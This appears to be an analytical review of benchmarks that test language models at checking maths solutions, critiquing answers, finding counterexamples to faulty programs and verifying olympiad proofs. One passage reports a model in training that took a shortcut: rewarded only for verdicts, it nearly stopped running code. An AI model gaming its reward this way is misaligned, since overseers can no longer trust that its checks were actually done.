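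The three examples mostly changed how strictly the models marked. Claude 3 Sonnet's balanced accuracy rose only from 62% to 67%, and GPT-4-Turbo's from 81% to 84%, so the gap between the two models narrowed from 19 points to 17. Unfamiliarity with the task, at least the kind that three examples can fix, is therefore not a good explanation of their gap.

Failure to return a usable verdict is a very good explanation for the specialised maths models' low scores. MetaMath-70B's rates are far below what guessing would give, so it must mostly have failed to return one. Zeng and colleagues report that such models tended to go back to answering the question, and that examples made this worse. With examples, DeepSeekMath's score fell from 11.6 to 0.1. This shows that the narrowly trained model's skill did not carry over to a new format, but it is almost no evidence of whether the model could have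 recognised a bad step.

Lack of practice at marking is harder to rule out as an explanation. Zeng and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B on the GSM8K training problems plus about 9,000 marked solutions, most with errors that GPT-4 had inserted. The trained model scored 10.5, while three maths models of the same size scored between 0.1 and 1.3. It located 21% of first errors, but its balanced accuracy was only 53%. Training on a modest number of artificial errors evidently does not produce a competent marker, but more training on real errors might. The o1 results do not settle the question either, because those models differed from the others in their training as well as in how long they reasoned.

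The paper has no experiment that directly tests whether models had memorised answers. If some models had seen GSM8K's answers in training, their direct scores would be too high, and the marking test might show their true level. Checking this would require direct scores on new problems of the same difficulty.

Claude 3 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V2 seem to have been worse than GPT-4-Turbo at marking solutions, although all three solved problems about equally well. The difference did not show up when the models solved problems themselves, which is the best argument for asking them to mark solutions instead. The data don't establish that "deeper reasoning" caused the difference, because training on similar tasks could also explain it.

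### Other subjects and newer models

*MR-Ben* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to 5,975 solutions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology, medicine, logic and programming. Three general-purpose models wrote the solutions. The score has the same three parts. Without worked examples, o1-preview averaged 58.9, GPT-4-Turbo 43.2 and Llama 3 70B 19.2. Scores again depended on the instructions. Even Llama 3 70B often scored near zero before the researchers told models to reason through the solution step by step.

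An experiment in MR-Ben helps explain the low scores for error location. MR-Ben took 100 incorrect solutions from each subject and told the models in advance that the solutions were wrong. Llama 3 70B then located 35% of first errors instead of 15%, so it had been missing many errors because it accepted the solutions as correct. GPT-4-Turbo barely improved, from 41% to 42%. Its difficulty was in finding the error, so getting better at recognising wrong solutions, or suspecting them more often, would not fix it.

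These results are all for old models. Scores on the direct test now have almost no room to improve, as CodeSOTA lists 99.2% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 99.7% for Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 in March 2026. On the marking test, *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) reports an MR-Score of 55.6 for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model small enough to run on a single large graphics card. That is above GPT-4-Turbo's 50.5, though Mistral-7B scored only 4.0 in the same study.

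By September 2024, o1-mini could judge whether solutions in MR-GSM8K were correct with a balanced accuracy of 94%, close to the ceiling. Locating the errors left more room for improvement, with both o1 models scoring 68%. GPT-5 later located errors at about the same rate in the flawed olympiad solutions in Hard2Verify, where the mathematics is far harder, so today's best models would very probably beat the o1 scores on grade-school problems.

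## Answering, critiquing and correcting the same questions

The direct scores used to interpret MR-GSM8K came from other tests, run by other people. *CriticBench* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) gave 15 models three tasks on the same set of questions: answer the question, judge a supplied answer to it, and correct that answer. (Luo and colleagues had used the name CriticBench for a different benchmark in 2023.) The models date from the era of GPT-4 and Llama 2, so the scores are out of date, but the three-way comparison is unusually complete.

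The 3,825 questions come from 15 existing datasets in five domains: mathematics, common sense, programming, symbolic reasoning (such as working out dates) and "algorithmic" tasks (such as counting the objects in a list). Each question comes with one answer, written by one of eight models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Vicuna families. A program compared these answers with the answer key, GPT-4 checked them for faulty reasoning and near misses, and people settled the disagreements. Of the supplied answers, 48.37% counted as correct.

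| Model | Answering | Critique | Correction | Correction, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74.33 | 86.04 | 69.96 | 74.80 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.72 | 59.88 | 51.24 | 61.22 |
| Mixtral-8×7b | 58.43 | 63.98 | 49.78 | 56.16 |
| LLaMA-2-70b | 55.53 | 52.48 | 46.93 | 55.35 |
| Baseline | – | 50.80 (guessing) | 48.37 (no changes) | 48.37 (no changes) |

- **Answering** is the percentage of questions the model gets right unaided.
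- **Critique** is an F1 score. The model writes a critique that ends in "correct" or "wrong", but only that final word counts, so this column really scores verdicts.
- **Correction** is the percentage of answers that are right after the model has revised them. The model sees the question, the supplied answer and its own critique.
- **Oracle** is the same percentage when the model revises only the wrong answers and the correct ones stand. Every model therefore starts with 48.37 points.

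The critique and correction scores here are for prompts that include a few worked examples.

### Why the critique column can't be compared with the answering column

GPT-4 seems to be 12 points better at critique than at answering, and GPT-3.5 seems to be 3 points worse. But the critique score is F1 on the class "wrong", the harmonic mean of precision (here, the share of rejected answers that really are wrong) and TNR. A verifier that rejects everything has a precision of 51.63% and a TNR of 100%. By this reference's own calculation, it scores

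2 × 0.5163 × 1 / (0.5163 + 1) = 68.1%.

That score is higher than every model's except GPT-4's. It is also higher than those of Auto-J (65.3) and UltraCM (61.1), which other researchers had trained specifically to write critiques. So GPT-3.5's score of 59.88 can't show whether the model is better at judging or at answering.

It is more useful to compare each model's critique score with the score it would get by solving the questions again. If 30% of a model's wrong answers matched the supplied ones, re-solving would give GPT-4 a critique score of about 85 and GPT-3.5 about 79. GPT-4's actual score is almost the same as this estimate, while GPT-3.5's is 19 points lower. The estimate is rough, but it gives no reason to think that GPT-4 had an ability to check answers separate from its ability to solve questions. GPT-4 also helped to label the answers, which may have raised its score a little.

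The weaker models' verdicts depended heavily on whether the prompt asked for an analysis as well as a verdict. GPT-3.5 scored 69.9 when asked only for a verdict and 51.4 when asked for both. Vicuna-13b rejected 22% of the answers when asked only for a verdict and 5% when asked for both.

### Does a wrong answer drag the model down?

Lin and colleagues report that, for the stronger models "from LLaMa-2-70b to GPT-4", correction in the oracle condition scored lower than direct answering. They infer that wrong answers from other models influenced the corrections. In the table, correction scored lower for GPT-3.5 (by 1.5 points) and Mixtral (by 2.3 points). The difference for LLaMA-2-70b is 0.2 points, or about seven questions. Correction scored higher than direct answering for GPT-4 (74.80 against 74.33) and the chat version of LLaMA-2-70b (55.66 against 51.53).

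These differences matter more than their size suggests, because the oracle column includes 48.37 points that do not come from the model's corrections. The useful comparison is between the share of wrong answers each model repaired and the share of those same questions it could solve unaided. The published scores give the repair rate directly, but only a lower bound on the unaided rate.

GPT-3.5 must have solved at least 28% of the questions that came with a wrong answer. Even if it solved every question that came with a correct answer, those would account for only 48.37 of its 62.72 points. The other 14.35 points must come from the questions with wrong answers, which make up 51.63% of the test, and 14.35 / 51.63 = 28%.

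| Model | Questions with a wrong supplied answer: solved unaided | The same questions: answer repaired | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | at least 50% | 51% | 10% |
| GPT-3.5 | at least 28% | 25% | 21% |
| Mixtral-8×7b | at least 19% | 15% | 13% |
| LLaMA-2-70b | at least 14% | 14% | 17% |

GPT-3.5 and Mixtral corrected fewer answers than even this minimum, so Lin and colleagues' inference is sound for them, and the true loss is probably larger than the table suggests. GPT-4's figures don't show whether the wrong answers caused it any loss. If it could solve 90% of the questions with correct answers, it could solve about 60% of those with wrong answers unaided, and the loss would be about 8 points. If it could solve all of the questions with correct answers, there would be no loss.

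Even where the loss is real, its cause is unclear. The correction prompt includes the model's own critique, so a model that has just called a wrong answer correct has little reason to change it. It may never have tried to solve the problem, rather than having tried and been misled. The answering and correction prompts also differ in wording and examples.

The ordinary correction column is easier to interpret because it covers all the questions and awards no points automatically. GPT-4 would have scored 4 points higher if it had ignored the supplied answers and solved the questions itself, and GPT-3.5 would have scored 11 points higher. Part of this loss comes from changing answers that were already right. The last column of the table estimates how often that happened, assuming that each model corrected the same wrong answers with and without the oracle. Of the 15 models, 11 made the supplied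 answers less accurate overall.

### Differences between tasks, and questions only one task gets right

Lin and colleagues report that models critiqued answers better than they produced them in mathematics and programming, but worse in algorithmic tasks. They suggest that wrong answers disrupt models more on tasks that depend on details, such as counting, than on tasks that depend on logic, such as writing a function.

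The base rate of wrong answers accounts for much of the first half of this pattern. In mathematics, 66% of the supplied answers were wrong, so guessing scores 57 on critique. The models averaged 48 on critique, well above their answering average of 35 but below guessing. In programming, they averaged 49 on critique, compared with 56 for guessing.

The weakness on algorithmic tasks looks real. GPT-4 answered 95% of these questions correctly, so it would have scored about 94 on critique by solving them again, but it scored 64. GPT-3.5 answered 90% correctly unaided, but when it corrected the supplied answers, the share that were right fell from 66% to 58%. It is less certain that attention to detail is the reason. Lin and colleagues also class symbolic reasoning as detail-oriented, and there GPT-4 did almost as well at correcting (92%) as at answering (93%). The algorithmic category is also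 narrow, since 250 of its 282 questions come from a single object-counting task.

Lin and colleagues also compared which questions each model got right in each of the three tasks. These sets overlapped more in larger models, but never completely. Every model correctly judged many answers to questions that it could neither answer nor correct. They interpret this as knowledge that the model does not express in its own answers, but guessing at verdicts would produce the same pattern. More surprisingly, models sometimes answered a question and corrected the supplied answer properly, but gave the wrong verdict on it. A model that re-solved every question before judging would rarely do this.

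### Scoring a critique by the correction it leads to

A model can judge an answer correctly and still write a useless critique of it. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked graduate students to assess critiques that the open model Qwen2.5-72B had written for 100 of CriticBench's maths problems. The model's verdict was right 81% of the time, but about a third of the critiques with correct verdicts missed the real error or described one that didn't exist.

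Tang and colleagues therefore grade the correction instead. The model checks a solution step by step, stops at the first error and rewrites the solution from there. Its score is the share of final answers that are right. The test has 2,093 questions from five maths datasets and three multiple-choice ones, and half of the supplied solutions are correct. In "cross-critique", the solutions come from other models, and Tang and colleagues chose ones that are hard to judge. In "self-critique", the model reviews its own solution, which the prompt presents as a student's.

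| Model | Direct | Self-critique | Cross-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 56.0 | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| Mistral Large | 58.9 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6 | 62.5 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0 | 61.0 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 54.1 | 55.1 |
| o1-mini | 59.3 | 62.6 | 65.6 |

Tang and colleagues compare the cross-critique scores with 50%, the score a model would get by leaving every solution unchanged. All six models beat that. But a model that ignored the given solutions and answered the questions itself would get roughly its direct score, and only Mistral Large and o1-mini have cross-critique scores higher than their direct scores.

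Results also differed between easy and hard questions, which the averages don't show. On GSM8K, the five models other than o1-mini solved 93% to 97% of the problems unaided, but got 85% to 91% right when given a solution to correct. On olympiad problems, they solved 31% to 48% unaided and got 41% to 54% right when given a solution. Four of the five would have scored higher on the olympiad problems by accepting every solution they were given, so these results don't show that they were good at critiquing. When Tang and colleagues supplied only wrong solutions, LLaMA-3.1-70B corrected 85% of them on GSM8K and 19% on the olympiad problems.

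o1-mini, the only reasoning model in the test, was also the only one to gain from reviewing its own work. Tang and colleagues conclude that the other models lag far behind it at critique even when they answer about as well. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. o1-mini's direct scores were strangely low on two datasets: 68% on the science questions of ARC, where the other models got 87% to 94%, and 20% on College Math, where they got 40% to 46%. Something other than ability, such as the format of its answers, probably cost it points there. Without those two datasets, self-critique lowers its average by 2.9 points, and its cross-critique and direct scores are practically equal (64.5 and 64.4).

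On the remaining four maths datasets, o1-mini gained 5 to 13 points from self-critique, but it lost 23 points on GPQA and 28 on MMLU-STEM, which are multiple-choice tests of specialised knowledge. Every other model also scored lower on those two. Tang and colleagues attribute the drops to the difficulty of the subjects, although the models had the same knowledge when they answered directly. The prompt also described each question as "a math problem", which probably lowered the scores.

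Whether a model corrects an error also depends on whose error it appears to be. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. Across 14 models without reasoning training, the success rate was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this gap, and reasoning models showed little or none of it. The gap should mostly not affect RealCritic's self-critique scores, because the model's own work is presented to it as a student's.

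### Comparing a correction with a fresh attempt

CriticBench and RealCritic don't report how well a model does unaided on only the questions where the supplied answer is wrong. Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, measured this for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 60 competition maths problems. The model gave its own answer either after seeing four candidate solutions or without seeing any.

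| Correct candidates out of four | With candidates | Fresh attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% |

Wrong solutions lowered the model's accuracy by 12 points, or almost half, while the gain from a single correct candidate was not statistically significant. Two of Farmanfarmaian's checks suggest that wrong reasoning may not fully explain the drop. Solutions to unrelated problems also lowered accuracy, by 16 points. And the model wrote much less when it had four wrong candidates to read, about 1,700 tokens (word fragments) on average against 8,300 for a fresh attempt, so it may have failed partly because it did less work. There is also some evidence that the candidates influenced the model directly. When Farmanfarmaian changed the final answers displayed with them, the model gave one of the planted answers 7 points more often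 than it otherwise would have.

Wrong drafts can also mislead larger models and reasoning models. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports tests in which open and proprietary reasoning models received one or two wrong drafts and were told to verify each one before solving the problem. Accuracy fell in most cases, by almost half on several datasets for GPT-OSS-20B and a 7-billion-parameter model.

In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) let small models retry programming tasks they had failed, up to eight times. A 1.5-billion-parameter model eventually solved 75% of all tasks when it started afresh each time, and 69% when it saw its failed program. Adding the test results didn't help. Models that saw their earlier attempt often wrote nearly the same program again (33% to 68% of retries, against 2% to 14% for fresh attempts). At 7 billion parameters the difference in tasks solved was no longer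 significant, and across six configurations, seeing the failed program did less harm to models whose first attempts were better. Verma also shows that a study could easily miss this problem if it compared repair only with not retrying. For the smallest model, repair with test results scored 12 points higher than not retrying but 6 points lower than starting afresh.

An incomplete earlier attempt can be useful. *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance* (2026) covers 198 maths problems on which the first attempt ended without a successfully submitted answer. When the problems came with a list of possible answers, keeping the draft from that attempt raised accuracy from 46% to 60%. A model can continue an unfinished draft, but it has to reject the conclusion of a finished wrong solution.

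### Current models

The newest results on both answering and judging come from engineering. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models 200 problems about the forces in trusses, the triangular frames that hold up bridges and roofs. The models solved between 64.5% and 97.0% of them. When given student solutions with one planted error, they named the faulty step at least 90% of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna, the weakest solver, located 91% of one of the two types of error. These results may overstate how much easier checking is than solving, because that type of error was always in step 1 and the other was nearly always in step 2. Each solution also came with its working and force diagrams, which a model solving the problem would have to produce.

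Models had more trouble with correct solutions when the student insisted that the work was wrong and asked where the mistake was. GPT-6 Astra still accepted 96.5% of the solutions, about the same as its direct score of 97.0%, and Gemini 4 Argon accepted 98.5%. GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model, rejected half of the correct solutions to problems it had solved itself, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected a quarter. Apostolakis and colleagues did not ask about correct work in neutral words, so some of these rejections may reflect a general tendency to find fault rather than deference to the student.

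## Finding inputs that break incorrect programs

A written critique needs a grader, but a computer can check some kinds of evidence. An incorrect program fails on at least one input, and running it on that input proves that it is incorrect. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test based on this, called REFUTE. The model gets a programming contest problem and an incorrect program, and has to produce a counterexample, which is a valid input on which the program fails.

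*Can Language Models Falsify?* calls REFUTE an "inverse benchmark", and the paper's workshop version has the subtitle "the Need for Inverse Benchmarking". The model is told that a program is wrong and has to find an input that makes it fail. Such a counterexample is closer to a critique than a verdict of right or wrong would be, though it doesn't show why the program fails.

### What counts as a counterexample

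Here is an invented example. The problem is to read a list of 1 to 100,000 whole numbers and print the largest total of any unbroken run of one or more of them. A contestant submits this:

```
best = 0
current = 0
for x in numbers:
    current = max(0, current + x)
    best = max(best, current)
print(best)
```

The program works if at least one number is zero or more. If they are all negative, the right answer is the largest of them, but the program prints 0.

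| Proposed input | Valid? | Incorrect program | Correct program | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, −2, 4 | Yes | 5 | 5 | Not a counterexample |
| −5, −3 | Yes | 0 | −3 | Counterexample |
| An empty list | No | – | – | Rejected |

In REFUTE, the model writes a short program that prints the input, so it can build inputs that are very long or need calculation. The scoring software checks that the input obeys the problem's limits. It then runs the incorrect program and a correct one that the model has not seen, and counts a success if their outputs differ. This requires problems with only one right output for each input, since otherwise two correct programs could print different outputs.

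### How Sinha and colleagues chose the programs

The problems come from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. Contestants can "hack" each other's programs by submitting inputs that break them. Sinha and colleagues started with 647 problems from 2024 and 2025, and filtering reduced these to 403. They preferred incorrect programs that had passed many of the site's tests, or that only human experts had broken. They also removed the 14% that random inputs could break, and ended up with 324 items.

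Random inputs break the program above far more often when the lists are short. If positive and negative numbers are equally likely, a random list of two numbers breaks it one time in four, while a random list of 20 breaks it about once in a million tries. A filter that tried short lists would have removed this program.

Codeforces does not publish its larger test inputs in full, so a model can't look up the one that broke a program. The problems are also recent, so models are less likely to have seen discussions of them in training.

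### What the models scored

The best solver, OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting, could solve an estimated 48.7% of these problems. But it found counterexamples for fewer than 9% of the incorrect programs, even when it could run code and see the results. The other four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-V3, did no better with the same help.

Human hackers often generate many random inputs with a promising structure and check whether any of them break the program. The models rarely did this, so Sinha and colleagues told them to. Most models then scored worse, although together they broke 6% of the programs they had previously failed to break.

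Sinha and colleagues also showed the models a correct solution, to simulate a future model that can solve every problem. This barely helped o3-mini. The main exception was DeepSeek-V3, which broke 15.1% of the programs when it could run a search and use the correct solution as a reference.

### Is breaking a program harder than solving the problem?

Sinha and colleagues estimated the 48.7% solving rate by applying the contest ratings that developers had reported for their models to REFUTE's problems; nobody measured it directly on those problems. Codeforces rates problems and contestants on one scale, and a contestant has about an even chance of solving a problem with the same rating. Under the usual formula, the chance falls to 24% for a problem rated 200 points higher and to 9% for one rated 400 points higher. The developers' ratings may come from other problems and more generous conditions,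 so the true solving rate could be well below 48.7%.

The experiment that gave the model a correct solution largely avoids this difficulty. A model given a correct program is in much the same position as one that has just solved the problem, whatever its rating. The model still broke few of the incorrect programs.

How the programs were selected is a more serious objection. A model that can solve a problem can break someone else's program by writing a correct one, running both on many inputs and looking for a disagreement, much as it can check an answer by re-solving the question. Sinha and colleagues removed the programs on which this method works most easily, about 14% of the total. If they had kept those programs and o3-mini had broken every one, its score would have been at most about 22% (0.14 + 0.86 × 0.09), still less than half of its estimated solving rate. But they also favored programs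 that had passed many tests, and the effect of that preference can't be corrected for in the same way.

Models scored much higher on a less selective test. Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, collected 200 incorrect programs for each of 500 Codeforces problems from 2024. They graded the programs as easy, medium or hard to break by which of the site's tests each first failed. GPT-4o, which is older than o3-mini, broke 31.7% of a sample of the programs, and the best model, Qwen3-32B, broke 43.8%. Even on the hard programs, the two models scored 25.2% and 33.2%. REFUTE's choice of programs is therefore probably a large part of the reason for its low scores.

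But these higher scores don't show that the models understood what was wrong with each program. Yang and colleagues also had models write test inputs from the problem alone. A single input written this way by Qwen3-32B broke 50.8% of the incorrect programs, more than the model broke when it could read them. The same was true of 16 of the 19 models. Two human experts, tested on 20 problems, went from 56.2% without the program to 93.3% with it. The two tasks used different samples of programs, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the humans made good use of the program and most of the models did not.

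This is also a good reason for REFUTE to filter out programs that random inputs can break. Without the filter, a sensible all-purpose input such as a list of negative numbers breaks many programs, so a model that ignores the program scores far above zero. The filter lowers that baseline, but it also makes a comparison with solving less fair.

Another problem with using REFUTE to argue that checking is harder than producing is that the model has to produce the counterexample. Counterexamples, like Sudoku solutions, are hard to find but easy to check. For example, a program whose only fault is being too slow may fail only on an enormous input with a particular structure. Low scores on REFUTE therefore show that counterexamples are harder to produce than correct programs, but they are little evidence of how well the same models would judge whether a program is correct.

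REFUTE shows that early-2025 models could rarely find an input that broke a subtly incorrect program, even when they had a correct one to compare it with. Their skill at writing programs evidently did not give them this ability. This does not establish that falsifying is harder than solving in general.

### Later tests of the same kind

People still cite REFUTE's original figures. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), published in October, repeats the contrast between 48% and 9% and calls it a "sharp asymmetry". Results on newer benchmarks are more mixed.

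*Beyond Problem Solving* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on solving problems and on breaking programs. Its benchmark, UOJ-Bench, uses real submissions to the Universal Online Judge, a Chinese contest site. The 479 "Easy" programs had failed the site's standard tests. The 1,046 "Hard" programs had passed those tests, but another user later found an input that broke each one. Xu and colleagues count only 42 such programs in REFUTE.

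The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved and the percentage of programs it broke, with one attempt at each. The second column is calculated from the published scores by difficulty. It excludes the hardest of the four categories, which contains 333 of the 672 problems and is comparable to the last problem of the International Olympiad in Informatics.

| Model | Solved, all problems | Solved, without the hardest | Broken, Easy | Broken, Hard |
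|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.8 | 58.7 | 61.4 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 25.6 | 41.9 | 50.7 | 36.9 |
| GPT-5 | 24.0 | 38.9 | 51.8 | 38.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 20.7 | 36.3 | 45.9 | 28.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.8 | 32.7 | 40.3 | 25.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.4 | 23.0 | 31.1 | 20.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7 | 12.7 | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 2.4 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 5.6 |

Every model broke programs at a higher rate than it solved problems, the reverse of REFUTE's result. But the problems and programs are not matched. The solving test includes every problem from the site's own very difficult contests, even if it supplied no incorrect program, while one problem can supply up to ten of the Hard programs. Without the hardest category, six of the eight models have solving rates between their two breaking rates, so neither task is clearly easier on this evidence.

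Memorisation may also have raised the solving rates. Models solved recent problems less often than older ones of similar difficulty, but their success at breaking programs was about the same for both.

In *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), the gap is reversed again. The targets were programs that had passed a benchmark's own tests but failed the official ones. The models worked inside an agent, which could run the program, calculate worst cases and revise a failed input. The solving rates below are for problems from the same collection, after stricter tests had caught some faulty solutions.

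| Model | Solved | Programs broken |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.6% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 76.7% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.5% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning off | 59.7% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 47.5% | 10.0% |

Unlike Sinha and colleagues, Shi and colleagues measured the solving rates by running the models' programs. All five models solved problems at a higher rate than they broke incorrect programs, even though the agent had several tries at each program. These results fit Shi and colleagues' view that hacking a program is often no easier than solving the problem. But the targets were again programs that had already survived a set of tests, and the problems were easy enough for the best models to solve about four in five. Together, the two benchmarks suggest that whether models are better at solving problems or at breaking programs depends heavily on which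 problems and programs the examiner picks.

Human hackers often fail too. *Codehacks* (2025) covers about a million hacking attempts on Codeforces, of which roughly four in ten succeeded. People choose which programs to attack, so a model given a fixed set of programs should not be expected to match their success rate.

### Verdicts with and without a counterexample

The newest results are from *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which asked models for a verdict on each program and, if the verdict was "incorrect", a counterexample. On UOJ-Bench, GPT-5.5 broke 78.7% of the Easy programs and 77.0% of the Hard ones, and Claude Opus 4.8 broke 77.0% and 67.1%. In the earlier study by Xu and colleagues, the best score on the Hard programs was 44.2%.

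Their figures also show how much more a counterexample demands than a verdict. On the Hard programs, all of which are incorrect, two models gave almost the same share of right verdicts:

| Model | Rejected | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B, without tools | 87.6% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.9% | 77.0% |

Qwen3.6-35B rejected most programs whether or not they were correct. Deng and colleagues built a second test, USACO-Judge, from 900 programs written for the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad contests, a third of them correct. On the test's harder part, Qwen3.6-35B accepted only 25% of the correct programs. Its balanced accuracy there works out to about 55%, barely above guessing, while GPT-5.5's is about 88%.

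The same shortcut appeared in training. Deng and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-35B on a set of programs, 85% of them incorrect, and at first rewarded it only for correct verdicts. The model almost stopped running code. Its tool calls fell from 4.9 per program to fewer than one, and its accuracy on new programs stayed between 56% and 58%. They then made most of the reward on incorrect programs depend on giving a working counterexample. The resulting model, Arbiter, broke 62.7% of the incorrect programs across both benchmarks, while the model without this training broke 40.6% with the same tools.

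Without tools, the untrained model broke only 16.1%, so running code helped it far more than it had helped the models in REFUTE. But Xu and colleagues found that feedback on failed attempts gave GPT-OSS-120B little advantage over trying again from scratch. Fresh attempts can be effective if a computer checks each one. With up to 100 attempts per program, Gemini 3 Pro broke 93 of a sample of 100 Hard programs.

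A working counterexample is also decent evidence that the model has correctly diagnosed the fault. Three competitive programmers checked 400 of Arbiter's written diagnoses. Excluding programs that did not compile, the accompanying counterexample worked for 71.6% of the correct diagnoses and 10.3% of the wrong or empty ones.

Counterexamples are much less useful for recognising correct programs, because failing to find one does not prove that none exists. On the harder part of USACO-Judge, Claude Opus 4.8 broke 87.6% of the incorrect programs but accepted only 67.6% of the correct ones. GPT-5.5 broke 92.0% and accepted 80.5%. The breaking tasks in REFUTE and UOJ-Bench contain only incorrect programs, so they can't measure how often a model accepts correct ones.

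Programs labeled "correct" are sometimes wrong, because the label usually means only that a program has passed every test so far. Xu and colleagues ran models on 5,060 submissions that had full marks and no known failing input. Most were for problems where people had found hidden errors before. With repeated attempts, GPT-OSS-120B found failing inputs for more than 10% of the submissions.

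## Checking olympiad proofs step by step

A computer can run a program to confirm that an input breaks it, but a person has to read a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose and decide whether each step holds. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours doing this for Hard2Verify, a benchmark that Pandit and colleagues released in October 2025 and published at the ACL conference in July 2026.

### How the mathematicians labelled the proofs

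The test uses 80 problems from ten competitions, nearly half of them from the shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). All became public between July 2024 and July 2025. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote proofs in separate steps, without tools. After Pandit and colleagues removed malformed responses, 200 proofs with 1,860 steps remained. Nearly four in five are open-ended, so a verifier can't simply compare a final answer with one it has memorised.

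The 52 annotators, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, had the official solutions to refer to. Grading a proof took 90 minutes on average, and reviewing it took another 63.

The annotators followed a strict rule: a step that rests on an earlier error is wrong, even if its own reasoning is valid. School examiners, by contrast, often give credit for valid work that starts from a wrong number. When a proof left out a whole case, there was no faulty sentence to mark, so the annotators marked the concluding step.

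*ProcessBench* avoids this issue by labelling only the first error, on the grounds that the correctness of later steps is debatable. The strict rule settles how to label those steps, but it lets one mistake count many times. The published rates imply that 158 of the 200 proofs contain an error, with 780 wrong steps in total, or about five per flawed proof. A verifier can therefore get several verdicts right by finding one early mistake and marking the steps that depend on it as wrong.

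### Three tasks, and how the request changes the score

Verifiers had to label every step, judge the whole proof and find the first error. A verifier's step labels determine its verdict on the whole proof, which it accepts only if it accepts every step. The main results for finding the first error come from a separate prompt, which the verifier answers with the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if there is none.

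Each cell gives balanced accuracy, then balanced F1.

| Verifier | Every step | Whole proof | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5 / 85.8 | 89.7 / 89.5 | 70.6 / 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4 / 83.1 | 85.7 / 85.5 | 52.5 / 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6 / 60.4 | 78.2 / 73.4 | 53.5 / 39.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.3 / 18.4 | 57.0 / 28.2 | 49.4 / 2.5 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro is close to GPT-5 on the first two tasks and far behind on the third. Some of that gap comes from the prompt. When Pandit and colleagues took the first error from the step labels instead of asking the model for it directly, Gemini's balanced F1 rose from 52.46 to 62.78 and GPT-5's rose from 69.72 to 75.66. This narrowed the gap from 17 points to 13.

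It would be natural to conclude that labelling every step made Gemini better at finding errors, but the underlying rates don't support this:

| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Correct proofs accepted | First error found in flawed proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for the first error | 22 of 42 | 83 of 158 |
| Asked to label every step | 34 of 42 | 81 of 158 |

The whole gain came from correct proofs. When asked to identify the first incorrect step, Gemini named one in almost half of the proofs that had none, although the prompt offered "no error" as an answer. Labelling every step improved GPT-5's results on both correct and flawed proofs, but it made the open model Seed-OSS-36B more lenient and lowered its balanced F1 from 45 to 34. A first-error score from a single prompt therefore partly reflects how that prompt affects the verifier's strictness.

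### Weak verifiers accept almost everything

The TPR and TNR for individual steps show what separates good verifiers from bad ones:

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted (TPR) | Wrong steps rejected (TNR) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 10% |

As verifiers get weaker, TPR drifts up towards 1 and TNR falls towards 0. This is the reverse of MR-GSM8K, where most general-purpose chat models rejected too many correct solutions. The prompts may explain some of the difference, since MR-GSM8K's prompt hinted that the solution was wrong. But flawed olympiad proofs are also easy to accept, because a fluent argument with a gap looks much like a complete one.

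Pandit and colleagues give two examples from Seed-OSS-36B. One proof established an equation at a single point and then treated it as true everywhere. The other split into cases and left one out. The verifier accepted both steps.

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, describe two ways a verifier comes to accept a flawed proof. Sometimes it repeats the flawed reasoning and judges it sound. At other times it fills in a missing argument and credits the proof with it. One of their prompts makes use of this gap-filling by telling the model to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

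### Longer reasoning and repeated runs

Verifiers did better when they reasoned for longer. GPT-5's balanced F1 on individual steps rose from 76 at low effort to 86 at high effort, and the score of gpt-oss-20B, a small open model, rose from 60 to 71. When Pandit and colleagues instead took a majority vote on each step across 4 to 16 low-effort samples from gpt-oss-20B, its score barely changed.

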